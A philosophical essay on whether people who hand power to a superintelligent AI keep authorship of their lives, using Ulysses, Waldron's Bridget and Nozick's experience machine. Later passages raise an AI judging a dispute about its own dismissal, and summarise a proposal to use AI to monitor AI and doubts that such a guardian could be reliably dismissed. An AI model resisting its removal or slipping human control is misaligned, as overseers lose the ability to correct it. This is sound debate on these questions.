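Giving up later decisions can be a way of carrying out your own plan. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he orders them to tie him tighter if he begs to be released. He begs, and they follow the order. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) uses this story to show that it can be rational to limit your own future choices.

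Ulysses seems to be the author of his escape from the Sirens even while he is tied to the mast. His crew respected him by keeping him tied rather than letting him drown, so authorship doesn't seem to require the power to change course at every moment. People do something similar when they put the alarm clock across the room. In 1996 Missouri began letting problem gamblers ban themselves from its casinos for life, and thousands signed up. When a casino turns one of them away, he is still carrying out his own decision, even if he is furious at the time.

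Humanity might reason in the same way. People know that they start wars, panic and put off dealing with problems until it is nearly too late, and they could ask an AI to take over for that reason. Insisting that they must always be able to take the power back would defeat the purpose, just as tying Ulysses up would have been pointless if his sailors had agreed to release him when he complained.

But Ulysses gives up very little. He knows which temptation he faces and roughly how long it will last. His crew follow his orders, keep sailing for home, and untie him once the ship is past the Sirens. Missouri also stopped making its ban permanent, and since 2012 it has let gamblers apply to come off the list after five years. A people that asked an AI to prevent nuclear war for thirty years would be doing roughly what Ulysses did, whereas asking it to govern forever would be like asking the crew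 to keep him tied up and choose where to go.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubts that the story fits a divided people. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he imagines Bridget, who has long been torn between different views of God. She settles on a strict personal faith, locks up her theological library and gives a friend the key, with instructions never to return it even if she asks. A few months later, her doubts come back and she asks for the key. Waldron argues that if the friend refuses, the friend is taking one side in an argument Bridget is still having with herself, not protecting her from a moment of weakness.

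A people is usually more like Bridget than Ulysses, because its members disagree in good faith about what justice requires. A majority that puts its view beyond the reach of later votes may call this self-control, but its opponents will experience it as a defeat they aren't allowed to reverse. Elster came to share much of this doubt. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he quoted the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others.

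Near-unanimous agreement would answer Waldron's objection on the day of the vote, since there would be hardly any opponents to bind, but not fifty years later if many people had come to think the vote was a mistake. Someone would then have to decide whether they had temporarily lost their judgment, like Ulysses hearing the Sirens, or had reconsidered, like Bridget. If the AI decided, it would be judging a dispute about its own dismissal. A waiting period would avoid this. For example, people might get control back if they still wanted it after two years, even if the AI thought they were being foolish. That would prevent most panics from ending the arrangement, and nobody would have to judge whether people's reasons were good enough.

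Ulysses's case therefore shows that people can keep authoring their lives without being able to change their minds at every moment. It seems to be enough that they set the purpose of the restraint and later regain their power to decide. Feinberg could still say that people are entitled to give up that power for good, but they would then be exercising their authorship for the last time, which Ulysses was not doing.

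### Having your life lived for you

Nozick's best-known example poses a harder problem for the idea that people only need the power to decide again. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagines a machine that can give you any experiences you like. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, thinking you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Everyone can plug in, and Nozick tells readers to ignore the question of who would service the machines if they all did, although a superintelligent AI would make servicing them easy too.

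People enter Nozick's experience machine freely and choose their experiences in detail from a large library. Every two years they come out of the tank for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years. Nozick still thinks we wouldn't plug in. He argues that we want to do certain things and not just feel as if we had done them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with something deeper than a world that people made up.

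Not everyone shares his reaction. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could return to their real lives. When he told them nothing about those lives, a little under half wanted to stay. So some of the reluctance to plug in may just be attachment to the life we have. People living in a utopia might be equally attached to it, whether or not it lacked anything.

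An AI's society would be real, with real friends and hospitals that cure actual diseases, so much of Nozick's argument doesn't apply to it. But he also imagines a "result machine", which produces whatever real-world results you would have produced yourself. If a researcher would have cured a disease after thirty years of work, the machine cures it this afternoon. He thought the most disturbing thing about all these machines was "their living of our lives for us". The patients would surely disagree about the cure, and they would be right to want it sooner. But the researcher would still have lost something, even if she had asked for the machine herself.

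A student who commissions a thesis loses the same sort of thing. Suppose she does it openly. She chooses the topic, meets the writer every week, reads each draft, has him rewrite whatever she dislikes, and can stop the work at any time. She may deserve to be called one of the thesis's authors. But she hasn't learned to do research, which is the purpose of writing a thesis.

Zhou describes a friend who had never done a tool-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, in which people use software to plan the fastest route through the game. After a couple of days of asking Claude to improve the route, the friend had a world record. The friend got exactly what he asked for, but Zhou felt that he himself didn't want this. He felt the same way when he watched a presentation whose slides Claude had obviously written. He is particularly proud of his own writing style, which he built over years and which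 an AI can now recognise from as few as ten or twelve of his messages.

These cases lack activity, and more chances to choose wouldn't supply it. Zhou wants a future that lets people perfect themselves instead of one that solves their problems for them. A utopia could easily provide part of this. People still play chess, though a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and still run marathons, though cars are faster. Work that other people need is harder to provide. Teslo complains that there are hardly any satisfying answers to how people would remain useful to one another. A nurse who knew that a machine would do her job better might keep working, but she would know that her patients were indulging her.

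People who want to rest are not obviously wrong. A man who retires at sixty and spends twenty years fishing hasn't failed to live his own life. If nearly everyone freely chose to be idle, they would have no complaint against the AI that allowed it. Someone who thinks an active life is better has a good reason to vote against such a society, but little reason to say it would wrong the people who voted for it.

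### Is the power to decide again enough?

| Case | What is missing | Would the power to decide again supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| An open request with no end date | A say in the design and in what follows | It would restore a say in what follows, but the design would still be the AI's |
| A promise to obey forever | All later decisions | Yes |
| Tocqueville's guardians | Practice in governing | No, since the citizens already vote |
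| Israel's request for a king | A way back | Yes |
| People born later | A part in the original decision | No, but they could make their own |
| Ulysses at the mast | Nothing, because the crew untie him | He gets it back in any case |
| The experience machine | Doing things, and contact with reality | No, since people already choose every two years |
| The commissioned thesis | The work | No, since the student can already change or stop it |

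The difference between deciding once and continuing to decide explains what is wrong with promising to obey, why the Israelites' request was reckless, and what the heirs could reasonably demand. It doesn't explain Tocqueville's worry or Nozick's, because the people they describe can already choose again. People can lose the power to decide, lose the ability to decide well, or stop doing things themselves, and different safeguards protect against each. Separating these losses is clearer than stretching "continuing authorship" to cover practice and activity, which would make the term little more than a name for whatever seems to be missing.

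People can also give up a decision forever without losing anything they care about. In 1980 the World Health Organization declared that smallpox no longer existed outside laboratories, and nobody complains that later generations can't vote on whether to have it. The power to decide again seems to matter only for questions that people would otherwise keep deciding, such as who governs them, what the law forbids and how to share what they have.

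On those questions, humanity may find it much harder to keep the power than to vote to keep it. Mowshowitz discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in control by using AI to monitor AI, and by keeping aligned systems far enough ahead to hold misaligned ones in check. Barak doesn't think this will succeed on the present course. It would also require a limit on how fast AI advances, and Mowshowitz reports that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. If Mowshowitz is right that the alternatives to handover are worse or wouldn't last long, humanity couldn't have a superintelligent guardian that it could reliably dismiss. Anyone who would accept a guardian only if humanity could reliably dismiss it would then have to vote against building one.
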